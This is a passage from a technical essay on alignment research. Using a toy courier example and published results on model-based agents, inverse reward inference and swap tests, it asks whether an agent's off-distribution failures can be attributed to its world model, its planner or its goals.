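Part of MuZero's advantage on new levels came from learning a model, apart from planning with it. The Q-learning agent's score rose from 0.36 to 0.45 when it learned a similar model but didn't use it to plan. Other ways of training the model to predict more than rewards, values and policies raised MuZero's score as high as 0.64. But on new tasks, reconstruction made almost no difference, and even the planning agent failed most of the time.

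Nobody told the agents the new reward functions, so an agent that would have pursued the new goal perfectly, had it known the goal, could also have failed. The table therefore doesn't establish that knowledge of the world generalizes better than objectives do, though someone who held the simple mapping might read it that way. Anand and colleagues list the need to discover the new reward among several possible causes of the weak transfer, along with training data biased towards the old tasks, a model that over-represents features important to those tasks, and a memory of only 15 frames. After further training on the new tasks, MuZero's success rates rose to 94.1% and 76.7%. The experiment can't separate failures of knowledge, planning and task recognition.

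### Planning with a judge for any task

*World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026) analyses how much an agent gains from being able to calculate the reward for a new task instead of having to discover it. The paper compares a planner with an imitation learner on tasks that share the same dynamics and differ only in their rewards. The planner learns the dynamics by exploring and can calculate the reward for any task. The imitation learner copies an expert's actions and doesn't see any rewards.

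With K training episodes, the planner's loss on every task shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, however many tasks there are. For any imitation learner, some set of tasks makes the average loss at least of the order of

min(H, H·|S|·|C| / K)

where H is the number of steps in an episode, |S| the number of states and |C| the number of tasks. An expert's action is informative only about the task the expert was doing, so the demonstrations have to be shared out among the tasks. The planner does not always win. Its guarantee is better only when there are very many tasks relative to the number of states and actions and the length of an episode.

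In this proof, the planner's advantage comes from its ability to score outcomes, not from its knowledge of the dynamics. In the worst case that Zhang and colleagues construct, every action leaves the agent where it is. Each state has one action that gives a reward of 1 per step, and this action varies from task to task. The imitation learner would do no better even if it knew these trivial dynamics perfectly. The planner would lose its advantage if it had to learn each task's rewards separately. The ability to score outcomes therefore makes the planner more competent here, although the simple mapping assigns that ability to alignment.

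A second theorem in the paper isolates a benefit of planning itself. Both learners have to learn about the rewards from data, and the rewards depend on the task in a simple, regular way. In one such environment, the best first action still switches back and forth many times as the task varies. An imitation policy that scores actions with too simple a formula can't represent all the switches, however much data it has. The planner stores only the simple description of dynamics and rewards, and computes the best action once it knows the task.

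World Action Planner, the robot system that gives the paper its name, uses a vision-language model, an AI model that handles both images and text, to score tasks. The vision-language model proposes a movement, and a learned world model generates a video of the likely result. The vision-language model then checks the video for problems, adjusts the movement and compares nearby alternatives. To test what these videos add, Zhang and colleagues ran the same agent without them. In a separate comparison, they gave an earlier planning method, VLMPC, the true outcomes from a simulator instead of a world model's predictions, and used the same vision-language model to evaluate them. VLMPC examined 16 candidates at a time, while World Action Planner examined six.

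| Success rate | Same agent, no imagined results | World Action Planner | VLMPC with true outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks in sequence | 42.0% | 72.0% | 46.0% |
| Objects in new places | 37.7% | 82.0% | 50.0% |
| New tasks in simulation | 40.0% | 78.0% | 76.0% |
| New tasks on a real robot | 10.0% | 65.0% | not tested |

In the first two settings, World Action Planner did much better with imperfect predictions than VLMPC did with perfect ones, so the accuracy of the transition model can't explain the difference. On new tasks in simulation, the two performed almost equally.

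Using the world model raised success rates by 30 to 55 percentage points, far more than search added to MuZero in its final tests. A likely reason is that the vision-language model can judge tasks the robot was not trained on, whereas MuZero's value function reflects the rewards it trained on. The robot results are not a clean test of zero-shot generalization, because for the new tasks the researchers first trained the world model on 50 exploratory attempts in the simulated environment, or on 10 failed attempts with the real robot.

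### Where to put the planner

One option is to count the planner as part of the agent's capabilities. This matches Soares's idea of a general-purpose ability to get things done, and it works well for PlaNet, whose search procedure contains no preference among outcomes. The courier that looks one step ahead then has a capability failure, as most people would say. But a test of the sharp-left-turn thesis would have to grade the planner and the transition model together, because grading only the model's predictions would give this courier a perfect score.

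Treating the planner as a third component, separate from capabilities and alignment, makes it easier to find what to repair. Van Seijen and colleagues could attribute a failure to planning because two of their agents learned their models the same way and differed only in how they planned. However, the thesis compares only capabilities and alignment, so someone would still have to decide which of them a planning failure counts against. A planner also has no quality of its own that an experimenter could grade in isolation, as the collapse under breadth-first search shows.

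For an agent like MuZero, it makes more sense to divide the planner between capabilities and alignment. The search rules belong with capabilities, but the policy prior and the leaf values still partly reflect the old goal. Extra simulations reduce the influence of the prior, whereas a leaf value loses weight only through discounting. With the discount factor of 0.997 that MuZero uses in Atari games, a leaf value ten steps ahead keeps 97% of its weight. Counting the whole planner as capability would mean classifying the courier that kept going to the north gate because of its old value for M as incompetent, even though it was competently pursuing its former goal.

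We can't simply assign the policy prior and the leaf values to alignment either, because they also contain knowledge. A prior that favours the bridge may reflect a past reward or the fact that the bridge used to hold. In World Action Planner, the same vision-language model both proposes movements and scores their results, so even searching and scoring aren't in separate networks.

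## What behaviour alone reveals about knowledge and goals

Shah et al. and Langosco et al. define goal misgeneralization by an agent's behaviour, so they don't have to divide its networks between capabilities and alignment. But this definition only helps if an observer can tell from behaviour whether an agent failed because of its knowledge or its goals.

### Four reasons to take a weak bridge

Suppose the flood has weakened the bridge, so that it holds half the time, and the courier takes it anyway. The bridge is now worth 5 to the designers and the road 9. An observer who sees only this choice could explain it in at least four ways:

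| Explanation | Bridge | Road | The courier picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| It does not know about the flood | 10 | 9 | the higher |
| It looks only one step ahead | 5 | 0 | the higher |
| It likes bridges, and gets an extra 6 for stepping onto one | 6 + 5 = 11 | 9 | the higher |
| It hates delivering, which costs it 10, looks one step ahead and seeks the worst outcome | −5 | 0 | the lower |

The transition model is wrong in the first row, the planner in the second and the reward model in the third. In the last row, the reward model has the wrong sign and the planner searches in the wrong direction, so the two errors cancel.

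Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this kind of ambiguity affects every agent whose rationality is unknown. They consider a machine that tries to infer a person's preferences, but the proof also applies to agents that aren't human.

1. An agent's policy π is the output of a planner p applied to a reward function R, so p(R) = π. "Planner" is a broad term here. It covers everything that turns a reward into actions, including false beliefs, biases and short-sightedness, so the courier's transition model counts as part of it.
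2. The observer knows the environment and the complete policy, meaning what the agent would do in every state. Further watching would add nothing.
3. A planner and a reward function are a possible explanation if together they produce π.
4. For any reward function at all, some planner does this. One example is the planner that outputs π whatever reward it receives.

Behaviour therefore doesn't constrain the reward function. If someone acts on a guess about it, then whatever policy they follow, there is a reward function under which their loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

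Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity, unlike the one from reward shaping, affects which behaviour is best. An observer can tell apart two reward functions with different optimal behaviour by watching an optimal agent in enough environments. But their ambiguity remains however many environments the observer uses, because the observer doesn't know whether the agent is optimal.

### Simpler explanations are no better

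Scientists routinely face many theories that fit the same data, and they prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether this would help, measuring the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Three absurd explanations do very well on this measure:

- The planner always outputs π, and the reward is 0 everywhere.
- The planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the agent actually does and 0 for anything else.
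- The planner takes whichever action has the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the agent actually does and 0 for anything else.

A few lines of code turn a program for π into any of these absurd explanations. No explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for π, because running the explanation's planner on its reward function produces π. The absurd explanations are therefore close to the simplest possible.

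Preferring simpler explanations also doesn't distinguish a reward function from its opposite. Every explanation has a counterpart in which the reward's sign is reversed and the planner seeks the lowest total, and the counterpart takes hardly any extra code to write. For example, the explanation that the courier hates delivering is the counterpart of the one that it looks only a single step ahead.

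These results assume a reasonable programming language, in which such conversions are short. The assumption is needed because someone could design a language that gave the sensible explanation a one-character name.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. Their evidence is about people. A sensible account of someone's preferences has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, and people disagree about which choices are irrational, sometimes even with their own earlier judgement. This argument is weaker for an engineered agent. The shortest program for PlaNet's policy might well be PlaNet's own search procedure and learned models. The sensible explanation would then be about as simple as the absurd ones, but an observer still couldn't use simplicity to choose between them.

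The observer needs assumptions about what rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and the observer can't get them from observation. People often agree about each other's motives, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must already share such assumptions.

### Agents and devices

The formal definition that Langosco and colleagues use builds in assumptions of this kind. They took its central test from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, who wanted to measure when it makes sense to describe a system by its goals. In symbols, the "agent" and "device" explanations of an observed path τ are two mixtures:

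agent mixture: p_agt(τ) = Σ_R η(R) p(τ|R)

device mixture: p_dev(τ) = Σ_d η(d) p(τ|d)

Here R is a possible reward function and d is a fixed rule for reacting to inputs. The weights η are how plausible the observer finds each one before seeing the system's behaviour. If agents and devices are equally likely at the outset, the probability that the system is an agent given that behaviour is p_agt / (p_agt + p_dev).

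Orseau and colleagues tried this on a grid with four coloured balloons. Their devices reacted only to the cell in front of them and their own last move. Their agents headed for one of the balloons and usually made the best available move.

- A system that ran in circles for 25 steps had a path more than 200 million times as probable under the device mixture.
- A system that turned whenever it met a wall also came out as a device, although an onlooker might have said that it wanted to avoid walls.
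- A system that took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away came out as an agent. The balloon was hard to reach, and this outweighed the clumsy route.
- A system that changed its target halfway came out as an agent only when the agent mixture allowed for changes of goal.

The last result shows how much the verdict depends on what the observer thought of in advance. Orseau and colleagues accept this and describe the verdict as a subjective probability.

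The test can distinguish purposeful from aimless behaviour. Langosco and colleagues used it to tell a policy that went to the wrong place from one that got stuck. If the system is an agent, the same calculation also gives a probability for each reward function it might be pursuing. But the test cannot distinguish a wrong goal from a false belief, because p(τ|R) has to come from a model of how an agent with reward R behaves. Orseau and colleagues assume the agent nearly always chooses the best action. Langosco and colleagues suggest a common alternative, in which a path's probability grows exponentially with its reward. The general theory allows for agents that are still learning about their environment, but in the grid experiments Orseau and colleagues worked out the best moves from the true map.

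This can mislead an observer about the courier. Suppose it makes three trips after the flood, all by the bridge. The observer considers two objectives equally plausible, "deliver to either gate" and "deliver to the north gate only", and assumes that an agent takes the better route 90% of the time. On the true map, the road is better for the first objective and the bridge for the second. The probabilities of the three trips are:

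- either gate: 0.1³ = 0.001
- north gate only: 0.9³ = 0.729

The courier may want exactly what its designers want and not know about the flood, yet the observer concludes, at odds of 729 to 1, that it wants only the north gate. At a single junction, the courier would not qualify as an agent under the device test, because the rule "always take the bridge" fits its behaviour just as well. On a larger map, where no simple rule explained its route, its loss could qualify as goal misgeneralization under the definition even though only its transition model was wrong.

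### Recovering knowledge when the goal is given

Suppose instead that the observer knows the goal and wants to find out what the agent knows. *General agents contain world models* proves that this is possible under the following conditions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities never change, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent can see which state it is in.
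- The agent accepts goals as an input. A simple goal is to reach certain states or take certain actions now, at the next step or eventually. Observers can string simple goals together in a fixed order, and can offer alternatives, so that the agent succeeds by completing any one of several sequences. The depth of a goal is the length of its longest sequence.
- For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

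The second and third conditions describe an agent with bounded regret over a large family of goals. From its policy alone, an observer can then calculate an estimate P̂ of any transition probability P, with an error of at most:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5, δ is 0.1 and n is 101, the estimate is within 0.075 of the truth. If δ is 0.9, the agent may have only a tenth of the best possible chance, but the estimate is within 0.22. Deeper goals reduce the error. The bound guarantees little about rare events because the error can be large compared with a small P, so the agent may know almost nothing about them.

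The method is a series of bets. Suppose somebody returns the courier to J after every attempt to cross, so that it can try the bridge repeatedly. The observer gives it a goal with two alternatives:

- sound the horn now, and then have at most k of the next ten crossings succeed
- flash the lights now, and then have more than k of them succeed

The courier can't affect whether the bridge holds, so its first action shows which alternative it considers more likely. The observer starts with a low k and raises it. If the bridge holds half the time, a competent courier flashes its lights up to k = 4. At k = 5 the first alternative has a 62% chance, so the courier sounds its horn. The observer estimates the probability as (5 − ½)/10 = 0.45. With more crossings, the estimate could get closer to 0.5.

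A courier that thought the bridge always held would go on flashing its lights until k = 10, which gives an estimate of 0.95. The theorem doesn't cover this courier, because it would do badly at many of these goals. But the paper describes a variant that covers agents that act nearly as well as possible according to their own model of the world. For such agents, the same procedure recovers that model, even if it is wrong. We could then use the bets to tell a courier that doesn't know about the flood from one that likes bridges.

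A courier that can plan only one step ahead could have a flawless map that no observer could recover from its choices. The paper proves that an agent may be perfect at every goal about the next step and still reveal nothing about any transition probability. Its choices show which action is most likely to reach a target, but not how likely that action is to succeed.

The paper's experiment used agents that broke the third condition. The environment had 20 states, 5 actions and random transition probabilities, and the agents learned about it from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. All of them failed completely at some goals, regardless of experience, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them. A simplified version of the procedure still worked, with the average error falling from 0.171 for the agents with the least experience and the shallowest goals to 0.031 for those with the most experience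 and the deepest goals. This is good evidence that the method works when agents have gaps in their knowledge, but little evidence about whether it works when they plan badly, because every agent in the experiment chose its actions by calculating the best policy for its own learned model.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes several of the conditions. The agent may act partly at random, as long as δ is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin between the two alternatives would always have at least half of the best possible chance of success, yet its choices would reveal nothing. For agents that don't randomize, goals with only two alternative sequences are enough, whereas the original proof combines a huge number of sequences.

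Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that can't see the full state. The goals still refer to the real state of the world, so an agent can achieve a goal without noticing. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, even an optimal agent might not need to know the underlying world.

### Why the two results are compatible

Armstrong and Mindermann show that behaviour can't determine an agent's reward function, even if the observer knows the environment and the policy, because the observer has to infer both the reward and the planner. *General agents contain world models*, by contrast, shows that behaviour can determine an agent's knowledge. Here the observer chooses the goals, and the competence condition limits how bad the planner can be, so only the agent's knowledge remains to be inferred. The condition also rules out the planner that outputs the same policy whatever its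 reward, because that planner would fail at most of the goals.

The goals in the theorem are instructions, however, and the theorem doesn't show what an agent pursues without them. A courier could bet accurately on every crossing and still like bridges. The theorem therefore provides a behavioural test of an agent's knowledge but not of its alignment. Even that test can't be used on the CoinRun agent, which was trained for a single reward and has no input for goals.

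Knowing an agent's goals and that its world model is accurate in training may not be enough to predict what it will do off-distribution. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers an agent that always chooses the best action according to its model of the world. The model correctly predicts the effect of every decision in the training environment, and the observer knows how the agent scores outcomes. In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. The observer wants to predict which one it will choose for patients whose blood pressure a second drug holds constant. Two models of the disease fit the training data equally well. In one, the treatments score 0.2 and 0.8 on average for these patients, and in the other they score 0.8 and 0.4. The AI could have learned either model,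 so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a decision. Roughly, this is easier when the new condition was common in training. *General agents contain world models* similarly notes that coping with a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. The bets could show what the courier believes about the bridge today, but not how it would respond to a landslide on the road.

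### Assumptions and interventions that help

An observer who can change the courier's situation learns more than one who only watches. The observer could first let the courier see crossings fail until it learns that the bridge holds half the time. Engineers could then build a direct road to the south gate. The road would be worth 10 and take only one step.

| Courier | At first | After seeing crossings fail | With a direct road as well |
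|---|---|---|---|
| Does not know about the flood | bridge | road | road |
| Looks one step ahead | bridge | bridge | road |
| Likes bridges | bridge | bridge | bridge |
| Hates delivering, looks one step ahead and seeks the worst | bridge | bridge | road |

These two changes distinguish the first three couriers from one another. The fourth is a twin of the second, so the two behave identically and no further experiment would distinguish them.

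Even the successful separations require the observer to assume that seeing crossings fail changes what the courier expects, not what it likes, and that a shorter road makes planning easier without making the road attractive for some other reason. Langosco and colleagues relied on similar reasoning when they let the CoinRun agent pass through the end wall to find out whether it was aiming to move right or to reach the wall. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies to all such experiments, but explaining their results with an arbitrary reward function would require a very strange planner.

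If the courier accepts instructions, the observer can also combine the two approaches by first having it bet, then using the estimate of the bridge revealed by those bets to interpret its ordinary trips. If it bets as though the bridge always holds, a courier that wants to deliver to either gate would prefer the bridge to the road. The probability of three trips by the bridge is then 0.729 for both objectives, so the trips, which had given odds of 729 to 1, are no longer evidence that the courier wants only the north gate. This works only if the courier uses the same knowledge for its bets as for its deliveries.

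For an agent like PlaNet, the most useful assumption comes from its code. Its engineers wrote the search procedure, so they know how far ahead it looks and that it prefers higher totals. If the courier has the same kind of planner and it looks at least two steps ahead, we can rule out the second and fourth explanations without any experiment. This requires looking inside the agent as well as at its behaviour, but only at the search code, which isn't trained.

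Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the value of knowing an agent's internal procedure with a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand and calls a bet. She may want to win money, and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter her opponent, Bob, by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is even better. These opposite motives lead to the same call. Reading the procedure Alice follows would show which motive she has, because in the first case she estimates her chances from the cards and calls if they are good, while in the second she estimates them from Bob's behaviour and calls if they are bad.

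But this works only if the variables in the procedure mean what their names suggest. Likewise, a module labelled "reward model" inside the courier may not represent only its goals. The scores of 0 for the bridge and −1 for the road had that label too, and they reflected an outdated belief that the bridge would hold.

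## Measuring which component caused a failure

Engineers who built an agent can test its parts, so they don't have to infer its faults from behaviour alone. Grading the transition model and the reward model separately, as the simple mapping suggests, gives two scores in different units, neither of which measures how much harm the errors do.

### Why prediction errors can't be compared directly

Suppose the courier's transition model misjudges its position by 3 metres on average, and its reward model misjudges payments by 2. These errors can't be compared directly because they are in different units. The same position error would be 300 in centimetres or 0.003 in kilometres. The transition model's total error also tends to grow with the number of quantities in the state, because it predicts several numbers while the reward model predicts only one.

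When an agent learns its own code for states, even the unit of its prediction error is arbitrary. Halving every number in the code and doubling the weights that read it would halve the error without changing the agent's behaviour. Min, Li and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*. When they removed the part of training that kept a model's codes spread out, the codes collapsed. Prediction error fell by four orders of magnitude, but the agent's success rate also fell on every task.

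Even within a single transition model, the larger error may not be the one that harms planning more. Min and colleagues compared a model's predictions for 300 action sequences from the same starting point with the actual outcomes. They split the error into a part common to all the sequences and a part that differed between them. The common part was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task, but in six of those 14, correcting only the smaller part ranked the sequences better than correcting only the larger one. A planner chooses between sequences, so an error that shifts every prediction in the same way may hardly affect its choice. In a separate experiment with another model, however, correcting the common part worked better on two tasks.

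Regret measures errors in different modules in the same unit. After the flood, the courier's transition model has a probability wrong by 0.5, and after the desk change, its reward model has a payment wrong by 5. Either error leads the courier to cross the bridge, which results in a regret of 4 for its designers.

### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma bounds how much errors in a model can affect its estimate of a policy's return. Kearns and Singh proved the original version in 2002. They showed that if every transition probability and expected payoff in the model is within α of its true value, then any policy's return in the model is within ε of its real return. The required α shrinks with the square of ε/(NTG), where N is the number of states, T the number of steps considered and G the largest possible return. This version uses the same α for probabilities and payoffs, so it doesn't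 distinguish between the two kinds of error.

Later versions give each kind of error its own term. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state the usual form, for rewards between 0 and 1:

|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

In the formula, V is a policy's real value and V̂ is its value in the model. ε_R is the largest error in the expected reward for a step, and ε_T is the largest error in the next-state probabilities, summed over all next states. With a discount factor of 0.9, the formula multiplies ε_R by 10 and ε_T by 45. With 0.99, the multipliers are 100 for ε_R and 4,950 for ε_T. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes from a similar lemma that reward error is not severe compared with transition error.

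That conclusion holds only when the errors are small. Lobel and Parr point out that the usual proof lets the model misplace a fresh share of probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than all of it. They derive the exact worst case:

|V − V̂| ≤ 1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

With a discount factor of 0.9, a completely wrong reward function (ε_R = 1) can cause a value error of 10, and a completely wrong transition model (ε_T = 2) can cause one of 9. Transition errors no longer appear to dominate when errors are this large, as they may well be off-distribution.

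In the flood example, such limits are far above the real error. Dividing the payments by 10 brings them into the required range. The courier's outdated model is then wrong by 0.5 about the expected reward for taking the bridge, and by a total of 1 about where the bridge leads. In the original payment units, the limit on the value error is 500 by the usual formula and 91 by the exact worst case, while the real error is 5.

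The example also shows a problem with using the two terms to identify which component caused a failure. The courier is mistaken only about the bridge, but the mistake counts as both a transition error and a reward error because the lemma defines reward as the average payment for an action. If the lemma defined reward by destination, as the courier's reward model does, the mistake would be only a transition error.

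Lobel and Parr show that if an agent plans perfectly in a wrong model, its regret is at most the value error for the best policy plus the value error for the policy it chooses. For the courier, the value error is 0 for the road, which is the best policy, and 5 for the bridge, which it chooses, so its regret is at most 5, and its actual regret is 4.

### Separate coefficients for dynamics and reward

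Agents such as Dreamer 4 learn a policy from imagined experience, which their transition and reward models generate. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, ask how much each model's errors contribute to the gap between imagined and real return. For deterministic environments, they prove that this gap is at most:

ε_rew / (1 − γ) + ε_dyn · γL_r(1 + L_π) / [(1 − γ)(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π))]

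Here ε_rew and ε_dyn are the largest one-step errors of the reward and dynamics models. The three L's are Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast an output can change as its input changes. L_f applies to the next state, L_r to the reward and L_π to the policy's choice of action. The result requires γL_f(1 + L_π) < 1.

The two coefficients differ because reward errors only add up, while dynamics errors can also grow:

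- A reward error of at most ε_rew on every step, discounted and summed, comes to at most ε_rew/(1 − γ).
- A dynamics error puts the imagined state slightly off course. The next step multiplies the existing gap by at most L_f(1 + L_π) and adds a new error of up to ε_dyn.
- The constant L_r converts the distance between the imagined and real states into a difference in reward. This conversion makes a vector error comparable with a scalar one.

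Suppose γ is 0.9, L_r is 1 and the policy always takes the same action, so L_π is 0. The coefficient for reward error is 10. The coefficient for dynamics error is about 16 if L_f is 0.5, and 90 if L_f is 1. If L_f is 1.2, the condition fails and the theorem gives no limit. The condition also fails for a planner that switches abruptly from one action to another when their values cross, because no finite L_π describes such a jump.

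Timor and colleagues found that the limit held in all 525 test problems. It was nearly exact in a few but usually very loose. At the median, it was about 286 times the real gap on synthetic problems, 29 times on standard control problems, and 65 times overall. A limit this loose can guarantee that an agent with accurate models will avoid large losses, but it can't show which model caused a particular loss.

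The paper also derives a formula for dividing a data budget between the two models, which was more accurate with direct measurements than with the Lipschitz constants. With the constants, the formula was off from the best ratio by a median factor of about 2,000 on 30 control problems. On a different set of problems, the researchers instead moved one model at a time slightly towards its learned version and measured the effect on return. The formula's median error was then about 6% in the nonlinear cases. The researchers warn that this procedure may be impractical at scale.

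### What faster learning of rewards does and doesn't show

Timor and colleagues also measured how quickly each kind of error falls as training data increase. They built an artificial environment from two networks with fixed random weights. One produced the next state, a list of 12 numbers, and the other produced the reward. They then trained separate networks to imitate them on between 2,000 and 200,000 samples, and tested these on 5,000 new samples of the same kind. The average squared errors followed these curves, where N is the number of samples:

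- dynamics error: 0.34 × N^−0.11
- reward error: 90.4 × N^−0.96

Ten times as much data therefore cut the dynamics error by about 22% and the reward error by about 89%. The reward exponent is about nine times as large as the dynamics exponent, and the two can be compared directly because exponents, unlike the errors, don't depend on the units.

The researchers attribute the gap to the reward being a single number while the next state has many dimensions, and they note that the ratio depends on the dimensions and architectures used. Another possible cause is their set-up. The environment uses a curved function to squeeze each number in the next state into the range from −1 to 1. The network that imitates the dynamics lacks this function, so it may be unable to copy them exactly. The reward network does not have this limitation. In 30 control problems elsewhere in the paper, both exponents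 were close to 1 and the gap disappeared.

The sharp-left-turn thesis is about situations unlike training, but these test samples came from the same source as the training samples. The ninefold difference is therefore not evidence against the thesis, even if the module that learned faster does correspond to alignment, as the simple mapping says. If the courier trained while its customer could be found behind either gate, more such trips would not prepare its reward model for a customer who can be found only behind the south gate.

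The random network defines both the reward signal and the intended objective, so the two are identical and the experiment can't reveal the errors that designers make in specifying a reward. The experiment doesn't support the thesis either, because it didn't test whether a reward model that fits its training data quickly settles on a misleading shortcut before the transition model has learned the relevant concepts. The slow fall in dynamics error is also uninformative about capabilities, because much of the remaining error may concern parts of the state that never affect a decision.

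*Scaling Tasks, Not Samples* (Liu, Ye et al., 2026), a paper on training one agent for many tasks, makes a related claim about robots that it calls "dynamics dominance": learning how a robot's body and surroundings behave takes far more samples than learning the reward for one task. If so, an agent that shares a transition model across tasks needs the larger set of samples only once, plus a small set for each new task. A model-free agent that can't share knowledge needs both sets for every task.

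The paper's theorem assumes dynamics dominance, and its experiments do not measure it. The paper supports the assumption with theoretical results in which the number of samples grows with S²A for transitions and SA for rewards, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, S²A is 10 million and SA is 10,000. The transition term is S times larger because a transition table needs an entry for every possible next state of each state-action pair.

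Their agent, which learned to control a simulated humanoid, improved as they increased the number of tasks from one to four to nine while keeping total experience fixed. But it trained its modules jointly, so the improvement does not show how many samples each module needed. The result is also harder to interpret because Liu and colleagues describe accurate reward prediction across tasks with different reward scales as a critical challenge, and they found it important to give the dynamics model the identity of the current task. Even if dynamics dominance is true, it concerns how many samples of a reward a module needs to learn it, which does not determine how well the module generalizes.

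### Swap tests

A more direct way to find which component caused a failure is a swap test. Engineers replace one component with a correct version, leave the others unchanged, and measure the change in regret. They then restore the original and repeat the test with another component. They have to calculate regret from the intended objective, and the correct reward model has to match that objective too, not just the training signal.

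For a courier that plans two steps ahead with outdated models, the results are clear:

| Change in the world | Regret before repairs | With a correct transition model | With a correct reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Desk change | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The error in the courier's stored value for the bridge was 5 in both cases, so it couldn't distinguish them. Records of past trips would not be enough either, because they show only a courier taking the bridge. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) proves more generally that passively collected data can't always show whether a bad outcome came from an agent's decision rule or its world model. The swap test can distinguish the two cases because it changes the modules one at a time.

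*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016) applied this method outside reinforcement learning, to a system that writes captions for images. Human workers corrected the output of individual components, and the researchers fed each correction back into the running system to see how the final caption changed. They found blame hard to assign because the components were entangled and improving a component did not always improve the result.

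*IMWM* (2026) replaced a planning agent's learned transition model with the true environment and kept the encoder, the scoring rule and the amount of search the same. The agent barely improved and did worse on one task. Its remaining failures occurred because the search did not find the good plans.

Swapping in a correct planner is harder, because exhaustive search is rarely feasible. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a test that takes less computation and works for tasks with a known solution. Their agents search much as PlaNet does, but score each plan by how close its predicted outcome is to an image of the goal. When an agent fails, the researchers score the known solution with the same rule. If it scores better than every plan the agent recorded, they classify the failure as one of search, and otherwise as one of scoring.

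The cause of failure varied between environments. In a task where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place, 17 of 20 failures were search failures. In a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, the known solution never scored better than the plans the agent had tried. The fault there lay in the agent's predictions, not in the scoring rule, which looks like the agent's objective. When Jia and colleagues applied the rule to real outcomes, it ranked a success above a failure 94% of the time, compared with 54% for predicted outcomes and 50% for guessing.

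### When two parts are faulty

Swap tests become harder to interpret when an agent has more than one fault. Suppose that after the flood the courier still believes that the bridge always holds, and that its planner looks only one step ahead. Engineers can repair the transition model, the planner, or both:

| Repair | Calculated value of the bridge | Calculated value of the road | Choice | Regret |
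|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | bridge | 4 |
| Transition model only | 5 | 0 | bridge | 4 |
| Planner only | 10 | 9 | bridge | 4 |
| Both | 5 | 9 | road | 0 |

Neither repair reduces the regret alone, but making both removes all of it. Someone testing one component at a time would therefore conclude that neither was at fault. Because the separate effects of the repairs don't add up to their combined effect, there is no single correct answer to how much of the regret the transition model caused.

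The test with a known solution can also miss a second fault. Suppose the courier has the outdated transition model and a search that never tries the road. The model assigns the bridge a value of 10 and the road a value of 9, so the test classifies the failure as a scoring failure. After engineers correct the model, the search still misses the road, and the test now classifies the failure as a search failure. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that a scoring failure does not rule out a missed solution.

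The Shapley value, from game theory, is a standard way to divide a joint effect. Each repair's share is its average contribution across every order in which the repairs could be made. If engineers fix the courier's transition model first, that repair contributes 0 and fixing the planner then contributes 4. In the opposite order, the contributions are reversed, so each component's share is (0 + 4)/2 = 2.

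The shares add up to the total regret of 4, but they hide how the faults combine. Three quite different situations give the same split:

| How the faults combine | Regret removed by repairing A alone | By repairing B alone | By repairing both | Shapley split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both repairs are necessary | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 and 2 |
| The faults are independent | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 and 2 |
| Either repair is enough | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 and 2 |

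The courier can also be in the last of these situations. Suppose it plans two steps ahead, thinks the weakened bridge holds 80% of the time, and overestimates the payment at the north gate as 12. It values the bridge at 0.8 × 12 = 9.6 and prefers it to the road. Correcting the probability would lower the bridge's value to 0.5 × 12 = 6, and correcting only the payment would lower it to 0.8 × 10 = 8. Either repair sends the courier to the road. Under the simple mapping, the Shapley value would attribute half of this failure to capability and half to alignment, although neither error would have caused a failure without the other. Someone who stopped after one successful repair would blame whichever module they repaired first.

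An error in one component can prevent an error in another from causing a failure. Suppose the courier thinks the bridge always holds, but also thinks the north gate pays 8 instead of 10. It values the bridge at 8, takes the road and has no regret. If engineers correct only the reward model, the courier values the bridge at 10, takes it and loses 4. The correction makes its behaviour worse because it still wrongly thinks the bridge always holds. Engineers can detect all these patterns if they measure the regret for every combination of repairs, which takes only eight tests for three components.

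Two papers test every combination of components in agents built on language models. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) replaces default modules with alternative versions, and *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) switches five components on and off, which gives 32 combinations. On a set of mathematics problems, planning had a Shapley value of −0.057, so adding it reduced accuracy on average. The agent answered 24% of the problems correctly with all five components, and 43% with only tool use, reasoning and reflection. These tests show that components interact in real agents, but they measure the benefit of having a component, not the harm done by errors in it. The 24% and 43% figures also come from only 100 problems.

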